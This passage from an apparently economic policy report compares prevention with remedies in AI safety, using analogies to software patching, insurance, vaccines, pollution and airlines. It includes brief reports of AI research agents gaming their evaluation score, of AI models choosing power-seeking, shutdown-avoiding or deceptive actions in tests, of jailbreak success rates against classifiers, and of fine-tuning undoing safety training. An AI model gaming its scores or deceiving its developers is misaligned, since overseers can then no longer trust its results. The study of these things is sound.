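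The two sets of results are compatible. Arora, Forman and colleagues compare vendors' responses to the same flaw, where customers can easily see who is slow. Jo counts all the firms in the market, whether or not they share a flaw. When there are fewer firms, each tends to have more users. A merger could therefore speed up patches by making the vendor larger and slow them down by removing a rival. If the earlier sales estimate held for large changes, a vendor that doubled its sales by buying its only rival would release patches about 18 days sooner, but the loss of competition would delay them by 52 days. This is only a rough comparison of averages across many products.

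### Why fast repair is not prevention

Both studies measure how quickly vendors provide a remedy, not how many defects they avoid before release, so neither shows whether rivals do less prevention. Speed could even be misleading, because in the 2003 duopoly model the firm that invests more in patching releases the product with more defects. A study of prevention would have to compare the defects in products at release, with similar effort put into finding them.

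Counts of reported flaws do not solve this problem. In 2018, Microsoft decided to rebuild its Edge browser on Chromium, the open-source software led by Google that also underlies Chrome. *Open at the Core* (Haese and Peukert, 2025) compares Chromium with other browser projects before and after the change. The number of people reporting security vulnerabilities in Edge rose by 271 percent. A buyer who judged Edge by the number of reports might have thought it had become much less safe, but the increase also reflects closer scrutiny. Every Chromium user can benefit from these reports.

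Microsoft also shortened the average time between releases of Edge from 203 to 53 days. Competing firms can therefore share some of the work of finding and fixing flaws without merging. However, a flaw in the shared code can affect all of them at once, as with AI products built on one model.

### Cheaper discovery without fuller repair

AI has recently made software flaws much cheaper to find. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude Mythos Preview could, when directed, find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Patches are also becoming cheaper to write. In some benchmarks, recent research systems produce patches that pass the available tests for more than 80 percent of the flaws, though someone had already located and described those flaws.

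In 2025, organisations nevertheless fully fixed a smaller share of the vulnerabilities in a catalogue of flaws known to be under attack, 26 percent compared with 38 percent the year before. The share left untouched rose from 12 to 16 percent, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures come from Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, which draws on more than a billion detection records. Sistany takes them from an account by the security company Veracode.

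These figures cover organisations that install patches for the software they run, not vendors deciding what to fix before release. They also cover only flaws that attackers already use, where the pressure to act should be strongest. According to Qualys, a research partner on the Verizon report, the number of such flaws detected on organisations' systems grew from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. If the remediation shares apply to these totals, organisations fixed about 22 percent more flaws than the year before, while the number detected grew by 78 percent.

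Sistany finds no public figure for the share of known flaws that vendors fix before release, so it is unclear whether making flaws cheaper to find has led vendors to fix more of them before release. Sistany argues that writing the patch was never the main constraint, because someone also has to check what else the change might break, adapt it to older versions and schedule its release. Sistany knows of no published breakdown of patching costs that would settle whether this is right.

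Organisations have long been slow to install security patches. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware hit hospitals in England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) examined eighteen years of data on medium and large American organisations. In an average month, 57 percent of them used software with severe vulnerabilities even though a secure version was available, according to *Software Vulnerability Management*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

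A patch that few customers install removes less harm, so it should displace less prevention. In the earlier example, suppose only a third of customers install the patches, so the team removes a quarter of the harm instead of three-quarters. The vendor would then need about 3,700 customers to justify the team, and would still test for about three and a half months. This assumes that the vendor bears customers' losses through a lower price. If customers blame themselves for not updating, the vendor has less reason to test for longer.

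Faster attacks also make patches less valuable. Bayer's security chief told a 2026 conference that vendors he had spoken to thought the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from days to hours (Infosecurity Magazine, *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*). Cheap discovery favours prevention by making scanning before release cheaper and patching after release less reliable, but cheaper patch writing favours an early release.

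The flaws that remain may also be the more serious ones. Sistany points out that organisations tend to make the cheapest fixes first and leave flaws in a system's basic design, which are expensive to change and often valuable to attackers. But some very dangerous flaws can be cheap to fix, such as errors in code that reads files from strangers.

### How far a filter resembles a patch

A successful software patch removes the defect, whereas an AI filter leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, like a firewall rule that blocks an attack without fixing the flaw. Sistany counts a flaw as remediated only if it is gone from the product, and treats a measure that only blocks it as a decision to ship with the flaw. By this standard, a chatbot whose filter blocks dangerous dosing advice still has a known, unfixed defect. Retraining the model is closer to a patch, but it may reduce the model's tendency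 to give such advice without removing it.

Software patches and AI filters also differ in cost. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, while a filter that checks every answer uses computing power each time, so its running cost grows with use, like the cost of repairing each car. The cost of developing the filter is fixed, as with a patch, so a larger market makes it more worthwhile. Research on safer training is also largely a fixed cost, so a larger market can encourage AI developers to do more prevention as well as more repair. This differs from the software example, where the only drawback of testing was delay.

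A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can update a filter for all its users at once, so a filter may displace more prevention than a patch that customers have to install. Cloud hosting gives software users some of the same benefit. In the American data, organisations that used it were 11 to 20 percent less likely to run software with a severe vulnerability. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer update the filter for everyone at once.

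Hosting is also a form of vertical integration. *Patching the Cloud*, a 2015 research note, points out that a vendor bears a larger share of the costs of defects when it runs the software for its customers. But such a vendor may not prevent more defects, because it can also repair them more easily.

Buyers find it hard to judge the quality of software or AI systems. A software vendor may release a program despite knowing of a serious flaw, and the customer cannot tell from the price. Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required vendors to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, but not flaws that vendors found themselves and left unfixed.

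Sistany proposes that buyers ask what share of the known flaws a vendor fixed before release. A buyer of an AI model could ask the same about dangerous behaviours found in testing, and count those blocked by a filter separately from those removed by training. But a developer could improve this figure by testing less, so the buyer would also need to know what the developer tested for and how thoroughly.

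## Evidence from health care, pollution control and transport

Research on American health insurance is closer to the question of competition and prevention than the studies of software vendors, which measure how quickly firms repair faults. The insurance research measures how much prevention firms do when another firm may collect the savings. An insurer that pays for cancer screening today avoids the cost of treating an advanced cancer years later, but if the member has changed insurers by then, the new insurer saves the money. Integration here is horizontal, with one insurer in place of several.

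### Insurers whose members leave

*Commitment, Competition, and Preventive Care Provision* (Li, 2023) studies the exchanges where Americans without health coverage from an employer or the government buy their own insurance. About 73 percent of members are still in the exchange a year later, but only 53 percent are still with the same insurer. Suppose a programme costs $60 per member and saves $100 in medical bills the next year. An insurer with competitors would expect to keep only $53 of the saving, so it would reject the programme. A single insurer serving the whole exchange would expect to keep $73, so it would go ahead. But even a single insurer has little reason to pay for savings that take five years to arrive. Only 27 percent of members are still in the exchange by then, so a programme would have to save almost four times its cost.

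In *Suboptimal provision of preventive healthcare due to expected enrollee turnover*, Herring (2010) set out this free-riding argument and tested it with a national household survey. People used fewer preventive services in markets where job changes moved them between insurers more often. But such markets may differ in other ways that affect health care.

Li's design deals better with this problem. States differ in their mix of industries, so a national hiring boom in one industry moves more people off the exchange in some states than in others, regardless of insurance quality. For each extra percentage point of members who left because of such hiring, insurers spent $5.31 less per member on prevention, from an average of $107. This estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval about $0.70 to $10). Use of preventive services also fell by about 0.8 percentage points from an average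 of 65 percent, though the statistical evidence is weaker. Care that brings no later savings, such as testing for a sore throat, showed no clear change, which suggests that insurers were responding to the savings they expected to lose.

These results concern people who leave the exchange altogether, so they test the mechanism but not the effect of the number of insurers. To estimate that effect, Li simulates replacing two insurers with one in a model of Utah's exchange. Spending on prevention rises from $106 to more than $300 per member, and average medical costs fall by 2.7 to 6.5 percent. A rough check gives a smaller effect. If the change raised the share of members who stay from 53 to 73 percent, the hiring estimate implies that spending on prevention would about double, to $212. Spending rises under both methods, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the model.

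Business stealing is almost absent in this market, because Li finds that people give prevention hardly any weight when they choose a plan.

More prevention does not necessarily make customers better off, because a single insurer can also charge more. In Li's simulations, the change in premiums ranges from a 3 percent fall to a 27 percent rise, and the average member ends up between $70 worse off and $48 better off. Gaynor and Starc report in *Competition in Health Insurance Markets* that insurer consolidation raises premiums. A spending floor works better in Li's model. Requiring every insurer to spend up to $190 per member on prevention lowers premiums and medical costs and raises insurers' profits, because when members switch, their new insurer benefits from what the old one spent.

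Some turnover also occurs because insurance is hard to search for, which Cebul and colleagues (2011) estimate raises turnover among employers' policies by 64 percent. Making policies easier to compare could therefore reduce turnover and increase prevention without a merger. Insurers also recover some of the later savings from prevention when former customers return. Schnettler, in *Large portion of people who leave their insurance plan re-enroll*, describes a study of one large insurer in which just over a third of those who left came back within five years.

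Employers face a similar problem, since many large American firms pay their workers' medical bills themselves. In *Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Employment-Based Health Insurance System*, Fang and Gavazza (2011) compare people who stayed in their jobs for different lengths of time. They use events such as plant closures, which end jobs regardless of workers' health, to separate the effect of turnover on health spending from the effect of health on turnover. Workers whose jobs lasted one standard deviation longer had about $500 more in medical spending a year. Retired people whose main job had lasted one standard deviation longer spent about $4,160 less a year.

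Fang and Gavazza calculate that, over 45 years of work and 15 of retirement, each extra dollar spent on health care during working life saves about $2.80 later. They stress that this estimate is rough and ignores the long delay before the savings arrive. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the saving falls to about $1.10, so the financial case for the extra spending is weak. The calculation also leaves out the value of longer and healthier lives. The spending includes treatment as well as prevention, so the study is better evidence for the general mechanism than for any figure on prevention alone.

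Broader comparisons show the same pattern. Li notes that countries with a single public payer manage chronic disease better than the United States does, and that American insurance markets with less turnover provide more preventive care than the exchanges. As Li acknowledges, these systems differ in many other ways, so the comparisons are much weaker evidence than the hiring results.

Health insurance is the most direct test of whether dividing an industry lowers prevention, but the mechanism applies only partly to AI. An insurer that pays for a vaccination loses the benefit when the member switches to another insurer, whereas an AI developer keeps its safer model when a customer leaves. The closest equivalent in AI is safety knowledge that reaches other developers through publications or researchers who change jobs. Harm that appears slowly may be another. If a model writes software with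 hidden weaknesses, the client may have moved to another provider before anyone notices, and the original developer may never bear the cost.

### Firms that sell both the preventive and the treatment

A single firm that earns money from the remedy may have its own reason to hold back prevention. *Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) explains why drug companies may earn less from a vaccine than from a treatment that removes the same harm. In its example, 100 people face a disease that costs $100 to anyone who catches it. If everyone has a 19 percent risk, a company can earn $1,900 either by selling a perfect vaccine to all 100 people for $19 each or by selling a perfect treatment to the 19 who fall ill for $100 each.

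Now suppose ten people are certain to catch the disease and the other 90 have a 10 percent risk. The expected number of cases is still 19, so the treatment still earns $1,900. But the company cannot tell who is at high risk and has to set one price for the vaccine. It earns $1,000 whether it charges $100 and sells to ten people or charges $10 and sells to everyone. If the vaccine costs slightly more than $1,000 to develop and the treatment slightly less than $1,900, the company develops the treatment, even though the vaccine would cost almost $900 less to develop.

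Kremer and Snyder's column *Vaccines, drugs, and Zipf distributions* points out that repeat sales, a more familiar explanation, are not enough to make drugs more profitable than vaccines, because a patient should be willing to pay as much up front for a single vaccine as for an equally effective series of pills. Their earlier paper, *Why Are Drugs More Profitable Than Vaccines?*, gives another reason, which is that a vaccine can slow the spread of a disease and so reduce demand for itself.

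The size of the bias depends on how unevenly risk is spread. Using American data on sexual behaviour, Kremer and Snyder calculate that an HIV vaccine would earn 26 percent as much as a treatment, or 38 percent once they allow for the lower incomes of people at high risk. For human papillomavirus, which is much more common, the two products would earn nearly the same. They also find that companies were up to 40 percentage points less likely to have developed a vaccine where risk was concentrated, as with sexually transmitted diseases. They find no such pattern for drugs, which makes it less likely that the gap exists because these diseases are harder to study.

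Kremer and Snyder show that a monopolist with a perfect treatment has no reason to add a preventive, since the treatment already lets it collect the full value of avoiding the disease. Society loses nothing, because the treatment cures everyone. The monopolist's interest conflicts with society's when the treatment is imperfect. Suppose the treatment in the same example removes only $80 of the $100 harm. Its seller earns $1,520, and patients still suffer harm worth $380.

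If the same company added a vaccine, its best plan would be to sell the vaccine to the ten high-risk people for $100 each and the treatment to the nine others who fall ill, for $1,720 in total. The vaccine adds only $200 because it takes away customers for the treatment, so the company would not develop it if development cost $300. A newcomer with no treatment sales to protect would develop it, because it would earn $1,000 from the vaccine. If the newcomer sold it at $10, everyone would be protected, and society would gain $80 after the cost of development. But the newcomer would also develop the vaccine if doing so cost $500, which is more than the remaining harm. Competition removes the incumbent's reason to hold back, but it can also lead to wasteful development.

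Marginal Revolution's *Vaccines* (2004) makes a similar objection to Kremer and Snyder's theory, arguing that companies in a competitive industry will produce any vaccine that pays, even if a monopolist would earn more from a drug. But a vaccine that can earn only $1,000 will not attract a newcomer if it costs $1,100. Kremer and Snyder prove that the largest possible loss to society is at least as great with several potential entrants as with a monopolist. This result covers only the worst case, in which costs keep out all firms but one, so it does not mean that competition usually makes the bias toward drugs worse.

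The history of Truvada, an HIV drug made by Gilead, fits the theory. Gilead got it approved as a preventive eight years after it was approved as a treatment, and the treatment continued to earn far more. Kremer and Snyder do not attribute the delay to any one cause. Testing a drug on healthy people, for instance, raises its own difficulties.

An AI developer would have the same conflict if it charged customers separately for filters, monitoring or help after incidents, because better training would reduce those sales. A rival without such products would have more reason to offer a safer model, and a merger would remove that rival, which counts against horizontal integration. The conflict does not arise when the developer includes its filters in the price of the model, because it then bears the cost of catching each failure and saves money by training the model better.

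The pricing problem may also arise in AI. A hospital would pay a lot for training that prevents dosing errors, while a games company would pay almost nothing, and a provider that cannot tell them apart would struggle to charge each customer what the training is worth to it. Providers can usually tell a hospital from a games company, so the bias against prevention should be smaller than for HIV.

The bias can also favor prevention. Suppose all 100 people face the same 19 percent risk, but half of those who fall ill lose $20 and the other half lose $180, which they learn only after catching the disease. A vaccine still earns $1,900, while a treatment sold at a single price earns at most $1,710, from selling only to the severe cases. Prevention is therefore easier to sell when customers face similar risks but very different losses. Kremer and Snyder also find that an insurer or government that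 buys for everyone reduces the bias against preventives. Some bias remains if the buyer negotiates after the company has paid for the research. Tsoy's AI provider recovers only part of the value of its safety training for the same reason.

### Cleaner processes and end-of-pipe equipment

A factory can use a scrubber to remove pollutants from smoke before it leaves the chimney, which is an end-of-pipe measure, or adopt a cleaner process that produces less pollution to begin with. This choice is much like the one between filtering a model's output and training the model. Frondel, Horbach and Rennings (2007), in *End-of-Pipe or Cleaner Production Measures?*, compared these choices at facilities in several industrial countries. Regulation tended to encourage end-of-pipe equipment, while expected cost savings and environmental management systems tended to encourage cleaner production.

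For example, suppose a scrubber costs 50. A new furnace that cuts pollution by the same amount costs 60 more than the old one but saves 8 in fuel, so its net cost is 52. If a rule limits emissions but leaves the method open, the factory will choose the scrubber, which is slightly cheaper. If the rule requires the scrubber, the factory will install it even when the furnace becomes cheaper. When the factory can choose, a charge of 5 for disposing of the scrubber's waste would raise its cost to 55 and make the furnace the cheaper option. Frondel and colleagues recommend such charges, on waste and energy use, to widen the cost gap between the two types of technology.

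An OECD synthesis report on sustainable manufacturing describes a shift from end-of-pipe equipment, which treats pollution after it is produced, to strategies that cover a product's whole life. Cheap remedies therefore need not displace prevention permanently, particularly where prevention also saves money. Safety training would have a similar advantage if it made a model more useful to customers or reduced the computing power spent on checking answers.

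For AI, the wording of a safety rule could matter as much as its strictness. A law that required output filters would not reward developers for training a model that rarely needed them. A limit on harmful answers, measured with the filter on, would let developers choose whichever was cheaper, training or filtering. A limit that also applied to the model without its filter would require some upstream prevention, but it might force a developer to pay for training when filtering would protect the public just as well.

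Pollution control is a good match for AI development in one important respect, since pollution mainly harms people who did not buy the product. However, Frondel and colleagues study why a facility chooses one type of measure over the other, and do not compare competitive industries with monopolies.

### Airlines under financial pressure

Competition could reduce safety by leaving firms with less money to spend on it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that, among 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, those with lower profits had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially the smaller ones. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (2024) found the same relationship among 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. Airlines with qualified directors and stable leadership also had fewer accidents, so some of the link between profit and safety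 may reflect good management.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University compared the finances of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 with their own targets. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012), the risk of an accident was highest for airlines close to their target and fell as they moved further above or below it. The data covered 915 accidents, from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

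The evidence conflicts on which competitors need the closest watching. Rose's results imply that the weakest firms are the most dangerous, while Madsen's imply that the danger is greatest when a firm can almost reach its goal. If Madsen's results carry over to AI, a developer one month from a promised release might cut more corners than one already a year behind. In the race experiments, by contrast, people took more risks when they were behind.

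The United States ended most federal control of airline fares and routes after 1978, which exposed airlines to more competition, yet accident rates continued to fall. Aircraft and air traffic control were improving at the same time, and federal safety rules remained in force. This is strong evidence against the claim that more competition must make an industry less safe, but it doesn't show what would have happened without those rules.

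The stock market's reaction to accidents may not be enough to protect passengers. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, find that airlines' share prices move sharply after accidents but conclude that these movements do not directly motivate airlines to improve safety. They attribute the movements to investors using airline shares as short-term investments.

If low profits do cause accidents, merging rival airlines could improve safety by making them more profitable. A subsidy could have the same effect, and so could a regulator that grounded unsafe planes, so that struggling airlines couldn't save money by flying them. For AI, this suggests looking at a developer's finances as well as the number of its rivals. Two well-funded developers could invest more in prevention than a single developer that was running out of money.

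### Restaurants that share a name

When a customer falls ill at one branch of a restaurant chain, other branches may lose business too. A company that owns every branch bears the whole loss, while a franchisee, who owns a branch and pays to use the chain's name, bears only the loss at that branch. Suppose an outbreak at one branch costs that branch 50 and each of nine others 10. Cleaning that lowers the chance of an outbreak by 10 percentage points is then worth 5 to the franchisee and 14 to a company that owns all ten. Common ownership here is mainly vertical, since it unites the owner of the name with the firms that sell under it.

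Jin and Leslie, writing in *Choices*, a magazine on food and agricultural policy, compared restaurants' average hygiene inspection scores. Company-owned branches of chains were cleaner than franchised ones, as the example predicts, but chain restaurants were cleaner overall than independent ones. A shared name gives each branch a reputation to protect, even though franchisees leave some of that work to others.

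These scores date from before 1998, when Los Angeles County introduced cards showing each restaurant's hygiene grade in its window. *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003) found that inspection scores rose after the change and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. The gap between franchised and company-owned branches also disappeared. Customers could now judge each branch separately, so franchisees could no longer rely on the chain's reputation.

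If users know which AI model an app runs on, a scandal at one app could drive customers away from others built on the same model, and the deployer at fault would not take their losses into account. Public grades for each app, like restaurant hygiene grades, might therefore achieve much of what common ownership would. But a hygiene inspector can see a dirty kitchen on an ordinary day, while an AI model's worst failures may be so rare that a short test misses them.

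### How the cases compare with AI

Three features help to explain why the results differ: who bears the harm, whether buyers can see quality, and whether anyone can undo the harm.

| Case | Who bears the harm | Can buyers see quality? | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | The member, and whichever insurer pays the bills | Poorly, and few choose a plan for its prevention | Sometimes, with later treatment |
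| Medicines | The patient | Partly, through trials and doctors' advice | Depends on the treatment |
| Pollution | Mostly people outside the sale | Rarely from the product itself | Sometimes, often slowly |
| Airlines | Mostly passengers and crew | Poorly, because accidents are rare | Not after a fatal crash |
| Restaurants | The diner | Poorly before grade cards, well after | Usually |
| Faulty chatbot advice | Usually the user | Partly | Often, but not after a death |
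| An AI catastrophe | Mostly outsiders | Hardly at all | No |

Dividing an industry reduced prevention most where buyers could not see it or did not value it. The insurers Li studied spent less on prevention because it won them no customers and they did not keep all of the savings. Among restaurants, ownership no longer made a difference once diners could see the grades. Faulty advice to users resembles these cases, so publishing test results might do much to protect users from it, even with many competing developers.

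Visible quality and mergers do little to protect outsiders, so charges and rules have to. Pollution is therefore a better guide than restaurants or insurance to the AI harms that fall on outsiders. The pollution evidence suggests that a regulator's choice of rule can push firms towards remedies as well as prevention.

A remedy can replace prevention more easily when the harm can be undone. A drug company can profit from a treatment that works, but an airline has nothing to sell to the victims of a crash. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that existential risks call for prevention because humanity could not learn from the failure and try again. Airlines and their regulators could learn from hundreds of accidents and thousands of lesser incidents, and none of the industries above has had to prevent a harm that its firms could cause only once.

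## What upstream methods and deployed safeguards cost and achieve

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes filters that increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent. A year later, Anthropic put the increase from their successors at about 1 percent. Because these figures concern the methods themselves, they are relevant to both horizontal and vertical integration, but none of the experiments below compares one developer with several.

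### The cost and catch rate of filters

These filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. They screen for text that could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

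Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about such weapons. A flaw counts as serious in the table if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious flaws per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
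|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last design applies a simple formula to numbers that the model already computes while it writes an answer, so it takes almost no extra compute. Only the 5.5 percent of exchanges that it flags go on to a full classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged one request in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so at most one request in 2,000 was wrongly refused.

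The evidence that the cheapest design is also the most secure is weaker. Testers found one serious flaw in it in about 198,000 attempts. If it had the same rate of flaws as the first design, they would have expected to find between three and four, but there would still have been about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information, roughly 1.4 percent succeeded against the best probe alone, and fewer succeeded when a classifier backed it up.

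None of these figures includes the cost of building the classifiers or the 1,736 hours of testing on the newest one. They also cover a narrow subject. A filter for faulty medical advice would have to judge whether each answer was correct, which may be much harder.

A deployer that only buys access to a model cannot use the probe, because it cannot read the model's internal numbers. It would have to run a separate classifier or rely on the provider's filter. A vertically integrated firm could use the cheaper probe throughout.

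### Examples of good conduct in the training data

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of general text. They then shape its behaviour in post-training, using examples of good answers and comparisons between better and worse ones. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether changes to pretraining have a lasting effect.

The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens of text each. The first used ordinary text, and the second used text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. The third used ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the fourth used ordinary text plus invented documents in which they behaved well. In both cases, the invented documents made up about 1 percent of the total. The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that offered two possible actions, one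 of which would typically help an AI system gain power, avoid shutdown or deceive its developers.

On questions that matched the invented documents, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Removing discussion of AI lowered this to 31 percent, and adding examples of good conduct lowered it to 9 percent. On questions with no matching documents, the good examples lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had not just memorised answers. Examples of bad conduct raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent on the matching questions and made no difference on the others.

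The benefit lasted through post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with good examples. The researchers therefore describe their method as a complement to post-training.

In the economic sense, however, the two methods look more like substitutes. Post-training lowered the ordinary model's rate by about 11 points but did not lower the other model's, so it added less where pretraining had already lowered the rate. The comparison is rough because the instructions differed before and after post-training, and the safety examples used in post-training mostly concerned misuse by people, not harmful choices by an AI system. Because both methods are upstream prevention, the experiment does not test whether a filter displaces either.

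Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI, but a developer can use the method without starting again. The researchers also tested adding the good examples only at the end, in one billion extra tokens. After post-training, that model chose the harmful action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had the examples throughout. If each token took the same computing time, the extra stage would take about 36 H100-hours, not counting the work of writing the documents.

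The larger drawback may be weaker performance. The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49 to 45 percent when good examples were used throughout training, and to 47 percent when they were added late. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance. A developer competing for customers on such scores might still care more about a two-point drop than about the computing bill. The models were also small, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through days of independent work.

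### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of a model of the same size. A keyword list cleared more than 90 percent of the documents, and a small classifier could check the rest. The two studies share an author and a baseline model, so they are not fully independent.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83 percent as many computing operations as training. The share of machine time may be larger, because the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or about 14 percent of the 20,000 reported for a training run of this size. The computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so the share would be about a tenth as big for a model ten times as large trained on the same text.

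Prevention and remedy therefore use similar shares of computing power here, one during training and the other during use. The remedy is much easier to change. A developer that discovers after training that its data filter's keyword list missed an important subject may have to train the model again, but it can update a classifier while the model is in service. Filtering can also remove knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs, although O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

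The filtered models did no better than chance on dangerous-biology questions when they could not compare the possible answers. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject removed from their training data, more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood.

Ordinary further training did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts how a model processes dangerous text. This supports the earlier concern that a deployer could undo the provider's safety training by adapting the model. The effects of data filtering are more likely to last after such changes.

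Filtering works less well on tendencies than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that a model may need examples of bad conduct to learn to avoid it, while precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can remove. The results of *Alignment Pretraining* fit this explanation, since adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a document.

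### When AI agents do the research

Upstream prevention also needs people to invent and test training methods, and AI agents can now do some of that work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten alignment failures in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, including deception and a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods. They trained with each method for about 30 minutes on one chip.

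Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score. They also improved results on tests that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that another automated system reduced failures such as political bias.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

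An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the chips used for training.

In a test closer to commercial practice, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, they found about 2,400 training examples that raised its safety score to 65 percent. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Anthropic calls the agents' solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure. That comparison favors the agents because they worked directly to raise the score used to judge them, and the score covered only ten failures.

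Cheaper research may remove a filter's cost advantage when the failure is known and there is a reliable test for it. A company that spends $1 million a year running a model would pay about $10,000 a year for a filter that adds 1 percent to that cost, and the bill would grow with use. The agents' research cost $960, which would not grow with use, but the company would also have to pay to train and check a full-sized model.

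But AI agents can make remedies cheaper too. Chen and colleagues suggest using the agents to improve monitoring. The same quick retraining can repair a model after release, when it counts as a remedial safeguard. A company that expects to fix newly reported failures within 60 hours has less reason to look for them before launch.

In the earlier example with two rival developers, the effects of cheaper prevention and a cheaper remedy can easily cancel out. With the cheap remedy (k = 1.25), halving the cost of prevention would raise each rival's prevention from 0.071 to 0.25. If the cost of the remedy also fell by a sixth, prevention would return to 0.071, because the remedy would then catch about 86 percent of failures.

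Agents also need a way to measure success. They can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed, and Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days. Testing each solution would then take much longer, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The agents also need supervision. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

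Anthropic has published the agents' code, a spillover that lowers the cost of prevention for its competitors as well.

### Models that anyone can run

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ways to limit harm after release. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filter, and the developer cannot monitor its use or recall the copies. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own filter, so its customers may still have some protection from faulty advice. But someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to add a filter, so the developer can rely only on the measures it took before release.

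Open-weight models are therefore the clearest case for upstream prevention, especially data filtering, which withstands further training better than other methods. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of training does not take much computing, but they expect good data to be harder to obtain. The mostly harmless research material they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But none of their defences held when further training was combined with documents that supplied the missing information.

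A developer may have little incentive to filter its training data. If it doesn't pay for harm caused by people who download its model, filtering earns it nothing, and removing useful biology may lose it users. One careful developer also achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model without filtering. Horizontal integration may help with this weakest-link problem, since a single developer could apply one policy to all its models. A law that covered every developer could do the same without a merger.

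### Substitutes against errors, complements against attackers

For ordinary errors, safety training and filters are probably substitutes. A patient who asks about a missed dose isn't searching for the filter's weaknesses, so better training mainly leaves the filter fewer errors to catch. To test this, researchers would need to measure how many medical errors a filter catches before and after safety training.

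Two measures can be complements, meaning that each achieves more when the other is in place, because an attacker uses whichever route is easier. Suppose an attacker succeeds 80 percent of the time by drawing on what a model learned in training, and just as often by giving it the same information in a document. Blocking only one route leaves the risk at 80 percent, because the attacker can switch to the other. Reducing the success rate of both routes to 10 percent lowers the risk to 10 percent.

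Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues partly support this. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use dangerous documents, which data filtering could not do. Combining the two resisted some attacks better than either method alone. But both methods change the model before release, so the experiments only compare two kinds of prevention.

An output filter on a hosted model checks every final answer, so filtering the training data as well may add little protection. If the output filter misses 1.4 percent of dangerous answers and data filtering halves the number the model produces, data filtering prevents 0.7 harmful answers for every 100 the model would otherwise have produced, compared with 50 without the output filter. The two methods are therefore likely to be substitutes on a hosted model while the output filter works. They become complements if the provider keeps dangerous knowledge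 out of the model and supplies it separately to trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, because access controls then provide more protection.

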